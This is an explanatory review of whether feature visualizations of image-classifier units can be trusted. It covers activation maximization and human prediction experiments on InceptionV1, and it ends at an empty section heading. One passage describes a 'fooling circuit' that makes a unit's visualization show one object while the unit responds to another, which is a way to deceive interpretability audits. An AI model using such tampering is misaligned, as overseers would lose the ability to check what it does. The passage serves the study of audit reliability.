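# How far feature visualizations can be trusted: human experiments, manipulated networks and theory

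## What feature visualizations are and what they are said to show

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that a computer adjusts step by step until it strongly activates one chosen part of an image-recognition network. Researchers make them to learn what the inner parts of a network respond to, because the network is just a long list of numbers. The technique dates from 2009, took its best-known form in 2017, and has since spread to neuroscience. Some authors have also proposed using it to audit AI models. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) describe both uses in *Don't trust your eyes* but dispute that the images are reliable enough for an audit.

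### Units and activations

An image classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each containing many units. In the simplest case a unit is a single neuron, which multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. That output is the unit's activation for the photograph. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the right label.

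Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers called a channel. The numbers are high wherever the image contains the pattern that matches those weights. Researchers often treat the whole channel as one unit and use the grid's average as its activation.

Most feature-visualization research uses InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet. It was trained on about 1.28 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, divided into 1,000 classes. Each unit in the last layer stands for one class, so we know in advance what it should respond to, but the units in earlier layers have no labels. The weights of a first-layer unit apply to pixels, so they can be displayed directly as a picture, and they often look like detectors of edges or strokes. In later layers, the weights apply to the outputs of other units, and displaying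 them helps a viewer very little.

### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed a way around this. Instead of displaying the weights, they looked for the image that drives the unit hardest:

x̂ = arg max a(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and ‖x‖ is the size of the image's pixel values, which the constraint holds at a fixed number ρ. Without the constraint, one could often raise the activation just by making the image more intense. The input to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels, and among all images of a given size, the pattern of weights itself maximizes that sum. Deeper units have no such shortcut, so the computer has to adjust an image step by step to raise the activation.

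The procedure starts from random pixels. The computer calculates the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the activation. It moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the activation, rescales it to the permitted size, and repeats until the activation hardly rises. The network's weights stay fixed. Erhan and colleagues named this method activation maximization.

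Erhan and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of network, using handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels and natural image patches of 12×12 pixels, and ran it from nine random starting points per unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This matters for later work because a single picture can characterize a unit only if the unit's response has roughly one peak. They also fed each unit's picture to the other units, and the pictures were mostly specific to the unit they came from. But with patches of 20×20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one answer. They suspected that the method had worked because their data were simple, and thought it perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a deep unit once images grow larger. By comparison, a standard input to an ImageNet classifier has 224×224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers.

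### Making the pictures look natural

On networks of that size, plain gradient ascent produces images full of fine-grained noise that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. It traces part of the noise to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

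Much of the work between 2009 and 2017 went into suppressing the noise. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought image-space optimization to convolutional classifiers, after others had used it on networks that learn without labels. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced several new regularizers, which are penalties or constraints that steer the search toward images with a more natural structure. The stated reason was that earlier versions gave "less recognizable images". However, a picture can become easier for people to read without becoming a better guide to the unit.

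By 2017 there were three main families of regularizer. Frequency penalties reduce differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step, which also weakens genuine edges. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can build up. Learned priors use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result photorealistic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

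In general form the objective becomes

x̂ = arg max [ average of a(t(x)) over random transformations t − λ · R(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets its strength. Not every recipe uses both parts. Olah and colleagues relied mainly on transformations, and on a change of coordinates: they described the image by its spatial frequencies and by uncorrelated colours, and took gradient steps in that description, which yields fewer high-frequency patterns. They ran 2,560 steps per image. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

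One more term deals with units that respond to several things. The computer makes a batch of images at once and adds to the objective a reward for difference between them. In Olah and colleagues' version each image i has a matrix Gᵢ, whose entry for channels p and q is the product of the two channels' responses, summed over all positions. Such a matrix captures texture and style and ignores layout. The diversity term is then

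C = − Σ cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ), summed over all pairs of different images i and j

so that it falls as the images grow alike.

The researcher must choose what to maximize, which may be one neuron at one position, a whole channel or an entire layer. For a class unit, it can be the raw score or the final probability. The raw score gives better-looking pictures, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely. The researcher must also choose the penalty and its strength, the weight of the diversity term, the transformations and the number of steps. Geirhos and colleagues say they know of no principled way to decide when to stop. For the six pictures in their opening illustration, they chose whatever looked best, which meant 512 steps for some and 6 for others.

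### What researchers claimed

Erhan and colleagues claimed only that the pattern that maximizes a unit "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". *Feature Visualization* (2017) made a stronger claim in its abstract, that the pictures are "idealized examples of what the network is trying to find". In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) proposed using the method in the testbeds of AI applications.

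The most important claim made for feature visualizations is that they show what causes a unit to activate. The obvious alternative to optimization is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, known as natural exemplars. Erhan and colleagues had pointed out that nobody knows how many exemplars to keep or how to combine them, and that it is hard to see which part of each photograph mattered. Olah and colleagues argued that optimization solves the last problem because "it separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes."

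Suppose a unit responds to dog fur, and most dogs in the dataset stand on grass. The natural exemplars will then show fur and grass together, and a viewer cannot tell which one the unit responds to. An optimized image starts from noise and changes only where a change raises the activation, so grass should never appear in it. This argument applies in full only to unregularized images, which are unreadable. A prior that has learned from photographs what usually surrounds a dog can put the grass back. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum, where weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but has less to do with real use, and strong regularization gives realistic images but risks bringing the correlations back. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later tested how much causal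 information survives in the images people actually look at by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of an image.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that natural exemplars have an advantage, because one can look at photographs across the whole range of activations, whereas optimization generally returns one extreme. In one of their examples, the optimized image for a unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 contained eyes and downward curves, and a viewer might have wrongly concluded from it that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Adding the diversity term produced images without eyes, which pointed to fur texture. The natural exemplars broadly confirmed that reading, and they included a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

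*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared feature visualizations with a baseline of natural exemplars. Participants had to pick which of two photographs activates a unit. They were right 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 percent with natural exemplars.

### Early doubts

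Some of the doubts predate the 2017 article. In *Deep Neural Networks*, a review for vision scientists, Kriegeskorte (2015) objected to how examples are selected. Publications tend to show units with striking pictures, and he suspected that such units may be the exception. He also thought that the meaningful signals might lie in combinations of many weakly active units, which even a perfect picture of each unit would not show.

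Olah and colleagues found that one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. Researchers now use the term polysemantic for units that respond strongly to several unrelated things. A single optimized image of such a unit may show only one of these things, with no sign that the others are missing. The diversity term helped with this problem, but pushing the images to differ sometimes introduced unrelated content, such as stray eyes. Olah and colleagues concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network, and wrote that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

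Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, made the broadest criticism. In their view, pictures of units encourage three assumptions that researchers seldom test: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a clearly defined job in the network, and that the neuron's behaviour represents the network's. Against the first, they cite an example by the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random noise, like television static. The image that maximizes this neuron may be a plain grey square. If the activation measures how probable an image is under the noise distribution, it peaks at the average of all noise images, which is uniform grey. But in high dimensions, almost every actual noise image lies far from that average, in a thin shell around it. The grey square therefore maximizes the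 neuron but is useless as a description of the images that normally activate it.

Leavitt and Morcos also worried that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, and that an evocative image can give researchers a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. They asked for falsifiable claims instead. For example, it is a weak claim that a unit for curves exists, while a strong one would be that disabling the curve units lowers accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. They also asked for controlled experiments with people whenever a method is supposed to inform people. Six years later, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judged that research that intervenes on a network's internals now states weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses, but that structural limits still keep it short of the ideal.

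### How a picture and a behaviour can come apart

Much of the later dispute is easier to follow if three questions are kept separate. The first is whether the picture helps a person predict how the unit responds. Borowski and colleagues found that it does, with qualifications. The second is whether the network processes the picture the same way it processes natural images. Geirhos and colleagues found that for much of InceptionV1 it does not. This does not contradict the human result, since a viewer can recognize a dog in a picture that the network processes very differently from a photograph of a dog. The third is whether someone who controls the network can fake the picture. Geirhos and colleagues showed that this is possible, though that does not by itself show that pictures from untampered networks are wrong.

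Their paper also contains a definition of unreliability, and in fact it contains two. In words, a visualization method is unreliable if one can change a unit's visualizations without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. That is the case of the same behaviour with different pictures. In symbols, with m(u) for the picture that the method gives for unit u, the method is unreliable if there are units u and v such that

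m(u) = m(v), although u and v behave differently

That is the case of the same picture with different behaviours.

Neither condition implies the other. A method that drew the same grey square for every unit would be unreliable by the formula but not by the verbal definition, because its pictures never change. A method that printed a unit's exact activations on all the test images and added a random decorative border would be unreliable by the verbal definition, because its pictures change while the behaviour stays the same, but it could not mislead anyone. The formula describes the real danger for someone who has only the picture and wants to infer the behaviour.

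Geirhos and colleagues' main construction, the fooling circuit, satisfies both conditions. It is a handful of added units whose output follows a feather detector on photographs and a donut detector during activation maximization. It therefore behaves like the feather detector but has the donut detector's visualization.

Whether a visualization misleads depends on which inputs count as "relevant" in the verbal definition. The donut picture accurately shows what activation maximization finds for the altered unit, and it misleads only as a guide to how the unit responds to photographs. Someone who cares how a network behaves on unusual inputs might count those inputs as relevant too. One reason Olah and colleagues gave for optimizing images was that it frees the researcher from the fixed examples in a dataset.

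## Experiments on whether people can predict what activates a unit

The simplest way to find out whether people can learn anything about a unit from a feature visualization is to show it to them and ask them to predict which photographs will activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues ran such a test in 2020, the first they knew of for units in a network's intermediate layers. A few months earlier, a group based mainly at the University of Bristol had asked people the easier question of whether they could recognize anything in the visualizations.

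### What people see in the pictures

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, studied units of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. For each unit, they made 100 feature visualizations and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel. They used a strong learned prior, which made these pictures more likely than most feature visualizations to look like something recognizable. Paid volunteers judged whether the pictures in a panel had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, named it. If the pictures shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, the correct answer was no. Five or six people judged each of 3,299 panels.

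For units in the last layer, the volunteers said yes 71 percent of the time, and at least four out of five judges saw an object for 59 percent of the units. The judges reached that level of agreement for only 4.3 percent of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1 percent in the layer after it. Even when they agreed about one of these hidden units, the object they named was usually not the one in the photograph that activated the unit most. The two matched for 34 percent of such units in the last convolutional layer and 23 percent in the next layer, compared with 95 percent of those in the last layer that the judges agreed on. The 34 percent is a rough figure because it is based on about eleven units.

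These numbers are evidence against the idea that hidden units detect nameable objects. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the pictures, because a unit that responds to stripes can have an excellent picture and still fail this test. The volunteers also reported only their impressions and never had to predict how the unit would respond to a new image, so their answers could not turn out wrong.

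### One trial of the forced-choice task

Borowski and colleagues asked people which of two ordinary photographs strongly activated a given unit of InceptionV1. Participants sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest, 60 centimetres from a screen. The right of the screen showed nine synthetic images that strongly activate the unit, and the left showed nine optimized to push its activation as low as possible. The two photographs appeared in the middle. In a hypothetical trial, the images on the right might be full of short, curved strokes around dark round spots, those on the left might show pale, straight grids, and the photographs might show a terrier and an office block.

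The participant thinks the terrier's eyes and coat look more like the images on the right, and the office block more like the grids on the left. Below each photograph are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, for "not confident", "somewhat confident" and "very confident". She clicks the 2 under the terrier, which records both her choice and her confidence. A green frame then appears around the correct photograph. She can take as long as she likes, but the computer records how long she takes. The next trial uses a different unit.

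Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice, and guessing gives the right answer half the time. The images at the sides are the reference images, and the photographs in the middle are the query images. Borowski and colleagues included low references because they measured activations before negative sums are set to zero, so a unit's value can go well below zero. They told participants without a technical background that the images on the right were the "favorite images" of a computer program, and asked which photograph in the middle would be another favourite. They concede on their project page that this amounts to asking which of the two photographs looks more like the images on the right.

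In other trials, the references were natural exemplars, with strongly activating photographs on the right and weakly activating ones on the left, or there were no references. The queries were always photographs. Each participant completed every condition, with different query photographs for the same unit in each, so remembering an earlier answer did not help. The trials without references show whether people can choose correctly from the query photographs alone, as they could if strongly activating photographs were busier or more colourful than the others. To check attention, the researchers included trials where one of the queries was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 such trials in the first experiment.

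### Queries from the extremes

Borowski and colleagues ran the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, which the network does not train on, through InceptionV1 and ranked them by how strongly they activated each unit. The weakly activating query came from the 20 lowest-ranked photographs. The strongly activating query came from ranks 91 to 110 from the top, because a small bug, which the researchers report, had cut the pool of top photographs from 200 to 110. The two queries therefore came from the top 0.22 percent and the bottom 0.04 percent of the dataset, which is close to the clearest contrast possible for a given unit with these photographs.

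The experiments deliberately used photographs that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly, to estimate the most that feature visualizations could help. If people fail on these clearest cases, they are unlikely to succeed on less clear ones. But success on them is little evidence that people could rank most pairs of photographs, which activate a unit to a similar, moderate degree.

The extremes also let participants answer by exclusion. Some explained afterwards that when one query clearly resembled the images on the left, they chose the other. Someone who solves a trial this way has used the pictures correctly but may not know what activates the unit.

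### Results

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and used 45 units from InceptionV1. Borowski and colleagues chose 36 of them at random, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of the network's nine blocks. They hand-picked the other nine because the units' pictures looked easy to interpret.

The scores of 82 ± 4 percent with synthetic references and 92 ± 2 percent with natural ones come from this experiment. The margins cover two standard errors across participants. With no references, participants were close to chance. Because guessing already gives 50 percent, the scores overstate how often participants knew the answer. If we assume that a participant either knows the answer or flips a coin, someone who is right in a share p of trials knows the answer in 2p − 1 of them. That makes 64 percent with synthetic references and 84 percent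 with natural ones. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural references, and much more often very confident.

The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without a technical background, and used 80 units, all picked at random from every second block. It varied how many reference images people saw and whether these included low-activation images.

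| References on screen | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine high and nine low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second experiment: one high | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Second experiment: nine high and nine low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |

(For a single synthetic reference, the paper's abstract gives 65 percent and its main text 64.)

People scored higher with natural references than with synthetic ones in every version of the display, including the two that the table leaves out. The first and last rows use the same display, but the score for synthetic references fell by ten points between the experiments, while the score for natural ones barely changed. The second experiment included lay people and had no hand-picked units, but Borowski and colleagues examined each factor separately and found that neither made much difference. The remaining explanations are the particular units tested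 and chance. Either way, 82 percent probably overstates how well people do with synthetic references on a random unit, and the advantage of natural references may be closer to twenty points than ten.

#### Experts and lay people

In the second experiment, experts and lay people did about equally well (p = 0.44), and both did better with photographs. This suggests that larger studies can recruit lay people online, although with 10 experts and 13 lay participants, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Experts who had worked with feature visualizations were not consistently better than those who had merely heard of convolutional networks. Computational neuroscientists, some of whom presumably knew similar images from work on animal brains, did no better than machine-learning researchers.

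#### Hand-picked units

Kriegeskorte had worried that publications show the few units with striking pictures. In the experiment, this selection did not seem to matter very much. Participants did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = 0.18) or for natural ones (p = 0.59). Borowski and colleagues did find a small effect when they pooled both kinds of reference (p = 0.035). The comparison is a bit rough, since there were only nine hand-picked units, all from the same type of branch, while the random units came from all four types.

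A striking picture may not be more useful in this task, which measures how well people match images. A dull texture can be as easy to match as a dog's face.

#### Differences between units

People did reasonably well in almost all layers, though the earliest and latest of the nine blocks seemed slightly harder. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to work best in the early layers, where units respond to simple patterns, but they didn't. They suspect that the diversity term and the use of the same settings in every layer made some of the synthetic images worse than they could have been. For one early unit, for example, the photographs clearly differed in whether their stripes ran horizontally or vertically, but the direction of the lines in the synthetic images looked random.

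Accuracy varied widely between units. For some units, all ten participants were right with both synthetic and photographic references, and the pictures of these units tended to contain clear object parts or shapes. For one unit in a later block, only four participants were right with synthetic references, compared with nine with photographs. For another unit, in the last block, four were right with photographs and nine with synthetic references. Since these were the two worst results among 45 units, and each rests on ten answers, luck probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, photographs may not be the better guide for every unit.

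Difficult units often had reference images with little in common, or with something in common that has no name. Sometimes the references gave conflicting cues. For one unit, the right answer was a photograph of a frog, but a participant could find eyes in both the high and low references. Borowski and colleagues were also often surprised when participants answered correctly, and could not say how the participants had done it. A high score therefore does not guarantee that anyone could put into words what the unit responds to.

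#### How intuitive people found the pictures

Before the main task, participants saw the synthetic images for three units next to strongly activating photographs and rated, on a slider from −100 to +100, how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs. The three units were hand-picked, which should have raised the ratings if anything, but the ratings varied greatly from person to person and averaged near zero. In the second experiment, participants rated the images again at the end, and the ratings improved significantly for only one of the three units.

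Afterwards, some participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to make sense of, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought. Participants got 82 percent right with these images even though, on average, they did not find them intuitive. How much a picture seems to explain is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps, which matters when people judge visualization methods by looking at the pictures.

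### Do natural references have an unfair advantage?

One objection to the comparison is that the queries were photographs too. A participant with natural references can match photographs to photographs, but one with synthetic references first has to work out what a swirl of saturated colour corresponds to in the real world. The reference and query photographs also came from the same dataset, and the top references and the top query came from the same 110 images. The validation set contains about 50 photographs of each class. If a unit responds mostly to a few breeds of dog, the references and the query may well show the same breed, and the participant would only need to spot a dog.

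The example of the fur unit and the dogs on grass strengthens the objection. The unit's top photographs show both fur and grass, and so does the query. A participant who wrongly believes that the unit detects grass will therefore pick the right photograph as often as one who correctly believes that it detects fur. This means that leaving out the grass cannot improve a visualization's score on this task.

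Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two replies. First, people mostly want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs, so natural queries are the right test. Second, advocates of feature visualization see an advantage in images that need not look like photographs, because such images supposedly show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, the advantage should appear when people predict the unit's behaviour, but it did not appear when they made predictions about photographs.

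I think both replies succeed against a practical version of the objection. Someone who has a large set of photographs and wants to know which ones will activate a unit should look at the top-ranked ones first. Being harder to read doesn't excuse the synthetic images, because a visualization should be easy to read. But the replies don't answer the point about fur and grass. Participants could have scored 92% with the photographs while learning the wrong cause from them, and the lower score for synthetic images does not show that they contain less information about causes. According to the project page of *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, comments on the paper from Olah and others prompted a more direct test of causes.

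The advantage of natural over synthetic references was 9 points with a single high reference and 19 points with nine high and nine low ones. If it came only from the photographic look that natural references share with the query, it should be about the same in both cases, because one photograph shares that look as much as nine do. The larger advantage with more references could mean that people compare the photographs and find what they have in common, which is a legitimate way to learn about a unit. It could also mean that with more photographs, one of them is more likely to be a near match for the query. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

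The synthetic reference images also activated their units about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to even this out by stopping the optimization as soon as the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had little colour contrast, showed hardly anything meaningful and looked no more like photographs. People can therefore read synthetic images only when these push the unit's activation beyond the range that photographs produce.

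### What a high score shows

Feature visualizations helped participants predict what activates a unit, although photographs helped more. Participants were close to chance without references and far above it with synthetic references, in two experiments and for units throughout the network. The visualizations therefore contain information about how units respond to photographs, and people can use it without training in machine learning. Earlier work had not demonstrated this.

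But the visualizations helped with one kind of prediction, under conditions chosen to make it easy. Participants had a clear contrast between the two queries, up to eighteen reference images and feedback after every trial. Borowski and colleagues say that people may do worse with less extreme queries, and that the task doesn't test whether the visualizations help with other jobs, such as comparing two networks. They also tested only one visualization method, with one set of parameters, so another method might do better. The scores are consistent with the theorems about how little a maximum reveals, because those theorems concern what a visualization can guarantee about an arbitrary function.

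One AlexNet unit that Gale and colleagues examined illustrates how the photographs at the extremes of a unit's ranking can differ from the rest. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies. I expect almost anyone who saw nine of them to choose a Monarch over a photograph from the bottom of the ranking, so the unit would get a near-perfect score in the forced-choice task. A reader would naturally conclude that it detects Monarchs.

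But the 1,241 Monarchs in the dataset are spread across the whole range of activations, and 72 of them do not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separates Monarchs from everything else, and more than 99 percent of the photographs above it show something else. That figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because Monarchs make up less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 720,000 photographs, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than Monarchs. Still, when the unit is moderately active, the photograph almost never shows a butterfly.

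The butterflies are as much a problem for natural exemplars as for synthetic images, because both show only the top of the unit's activation range. The forced-choice task draws its queries from the top and bottom of that range, so it tests little of what lies between.

### Replications and related experiments

The second experiment replicated the main result of the first, and *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* reports that the same group in Tübingen later replicated it online with a subset of the units. No outside group appears to have rerun the experiment. This is less of a concern for the advantage of photographs, which was large and appeared each time, than for the size of the benefit from synthetic images, which varied between the two laboratory experiments.

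The experiments most closely related to the forced-choice study addressed somewhat different questions. In a 2023 conference abstract, *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein, Brendel and Felix Wichmann had participants match five sets of natural exemplars to find an upper bound on what the visualizations convey. Their verdict was negative, as the title indicates. Brendel also co-authored the forced-choice study, so this is not an independent check.

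In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), a separate group, used a new protocol. They showed people a feature visualization together with maps of which image regions matter, and asked where in a new image the feature would be active. The features came from vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches, and from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Networks trained with labels were consistently easier for people to predict than self-supervised and foundation models. The experiment supports the general approach of scoring explanations by people's predictions, but it does not test whether Borowski and colleagues' numbers for InceptionV1 can be reproduced.

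## Experiments on whether people can predict the effect of covering part of an image

In Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice task, a participant who wrongly believed that the fur unit detects grass could score as well as one who knew it detects fur. Covering part of a photograph can distinguish these beliefs, because the unit's activation should drop when a square hides the fur but change little when it hides the grass. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues bases its experiment on this difference.

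### Prediction as a test of causal understanding

The experiments tested the claim that optimized images isolate what causes a unit to activate. *Feature Visualization* illustrates this claim with units whose function is unclear from the natural images that strongly activate them. One unit might detect baseballs or only stripes, and another might detect animal faces or only snouts.

Zimmermann and colleagues took their idea of causal understanding from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for whom someone who understands a cause can predict how changing it would change the effect. A person who has learned from a picture that a unit responds to snouts should then predict that hiding the snout will lower the activation more than hiding the ears. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed a related test for explanations in general, in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an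 explanation, and says what must change to produce a different output. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified this to a choice between two ready-made changes, which made it practical to test hundreds of people.

### The covering task

Each trial showed a photograph that activates one unit of InceptionV1 very strongly. Below it were two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels hiding about a sixth of the picture. The square had the average colour of the pixels it covered. A program compared the unit's activation for all possible positions of the square, then placed it where the activation was lowest in one copy and highest in the other. The participant had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more strongly and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. The instructions did not mention units and asked which image a machine would favour.

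The photographs came from a random half of ImageNet's training set, about 600,000 images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 of the units chosen at random for the first laboratory experiment. They took two from each of the network's nine blocks, one from the branch with 3×3 weights and one from the branch that pools neighbouring values. With ten photographs per unit, there were 180 different trials.

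Five groups of participants saw different reference images:

- nine synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' method;
- nine natural exemplars, ranked just below the photographs used as queries;
- a mixture of five natural exemplars and four synthetic images, because researchers often look at both together;
- nine natural exemplars, blurred except for one square, which sat where it kept the activation highest and so pointed to the part that mattered;
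- no references.

Participants saw no weakly activating references, so they could not answer by exclusion, a shortcut that affects accuracy in the original task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references in that task with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give a viewer almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly in 60.0 percent of trials for one network and 53.6 percent for another.

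### Participants and exclusion rules

The researchers recruited 323 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 250, fifty in each group. Each participant answered 18 trials without feedback, mixed with three easy ones as attention checks.

The researchers set five exclusion rules before collecting data. Participants had to get all four trials in a practice block right within five attempts, answer at least two of the three attention checks correctly, and choose each side at least once. They also had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and finish the whole experiment in between 90 seconds and 15 minutes. The minimum times were shorter for the group without references. That group also did not have to pass the practice block, because practice trials without references have no obvious right answer.

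The two first authors answered all 180 trials in all five conditions as well, to estimate the best that a person could do.

### Results

| References | Online participants | Two experts | Time per trial (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

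The margins cover two standard errors. For synthetic references, the paper's abstract gives 68 percent, while its text and figure give 67.

Online participants did significantly better with any kind of reference than with none, and the four kinds did not differ significantly. After the same correction for guessing as in the forced-choice task, people knew the answer in 20 percent of trials without references and 34 percent with synthetic ones, so the synthetic references helped in about one trial in seven.

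The synthetic group did not do better than the natural group, which it should have if optimized images were better at isolating causes. The two experts did four points better with photographs, but two people are too few to show that this small difference is meaningful. Blurring everything except the important part didn't help either, and it made people slower.

The practice rule applied only to the groups with references, so part of their seven-point gain could come from stricter selection. The experts were not selected this way and also gained seven points with synthetic references. However, they always did the trials without references first and saw the same photographs again in the later conditions, which weakens their comparison.

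### How far simple rules get

People scored 60 percent without any information about the unit, so the photographs themselves must contain clues to the answer. Zimmermann and colleagues tried four rules that someone could follow without references. One rule, choosing the copy whose square lies farther from the centre, scores 49 percent, no better than guessing. Another, choosing the copy whose square covers the region people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze, scores 61 percent. A third, choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied patch, such as a piece of blue sky, scores 63 percent.

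The fourth rule, which also reaches 63 percent, is to keep the main object in the photograph visible. Three of the authors judged which square hid less of that object. In 58 of the 180 trials their judgements gave no clear answer, often because the photograph had no single main object, and the researchers chose an answer at random. The 63 percent is the average of the three authors' separate scores. In an appendix, they report that their majority vote scores 70 percent, higher than any online group with references.

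These rules probably work because the network learned to recognize objects, so a patch of the main object matters more to a typical unit than a patch of sky. In the paper's comparison, references add at most 4 points to what a person could get from a simple rule, and they add nothing with the majority vote.

### Agreement between participants

Two groups can reach the same score while getting different trials right. To see whether people answered alike, Zimmermann and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa for each pair of participants who saw the same photographs:

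κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of trials on which the two gave the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each picks left or right. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Two people who pick left and right equally often agree by chance on half the trials, so for them a kappa of 0.40 means they gave the same answer on 70 percent of trials.

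The average kappa between two people was 0.33 with natural references, 0.28 without references, and only 0.14 with synthetic references. Two people who were each right on a random 67 percent of trials would reach a kappa of about 0.12. People with synthetic references therefore agreed hardly more than their scores alone would produce, which suggests that they interpreted the same images differently. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the difference to people being more used to photographs and taking more consistent information from them.

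The highest value, 0.40, was between people with natural references and the rule based on human gaze. This would fit the explanation that people were consistent because they often chose the copy that left the most eye-catching region visible, whatever the references showed.

### Differences between units and between photographs

Scores varied more between units than between kinds of reference. People did only slightly better than chance on most units, much better on a few, and clearly worse than chance on one unit in the second block. The paper's examples show why some units were easier. An easy unit in the eighth block seems to respond to yellow and black together, and this combination is visible in both the references and the photographs to be judged. For the unit in the second block, it is hard to see what the images in either set have in common.

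In some trials there was also little to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much the position of the square mattered with

d = (a_high − a_low) / a_original

where a_high and a_low are the activations for the two covered copies and a_original is the activation for the uncovered photograph. Even though all the photographs activated their units very strongly, d varied widely, and people tended to do better when it was large. The rank correlation between d and accuracy, which is 1 when the two rise together without exception, was between 0.43 and 0.60 for units in the pooling branch, depending on the references. For units in the 3×3 branch it was between 0.05 and 0.24.

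A low score for a unit can therefore mean that the pictures failed to explain it, or that the unit responds to something spread over the whole photograph, such as a texture, so that covering one square makes little difference, wherever that square is.

### The forced-choice task online

The low scores might have come from careless online workers. Before relying on such workers, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the forced-choice task with the two photographs on the same platform, using only the nine units from the 3×3 branch. They recruited 130 people for each kind of reference, calculating that this would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory. Participants were right 84 ± 3 percent of the time with natural references and 65 ± 3 percent with synthetic ones. The advantage of natural references was larger than in the first laboratory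 experiment, so online participants can evidently do this kind of task.

The same nine units make up half of those in the covering experiment, where the 19-point advantage disappeared. One explanation is that much of the advantage came from overall resemblance, which doesn't help people choose between two copies of the same photograph. This would support the objection about fur and grass. The other explanation is that the covering task is too coarse to detect a real difference.

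### Limits of the design

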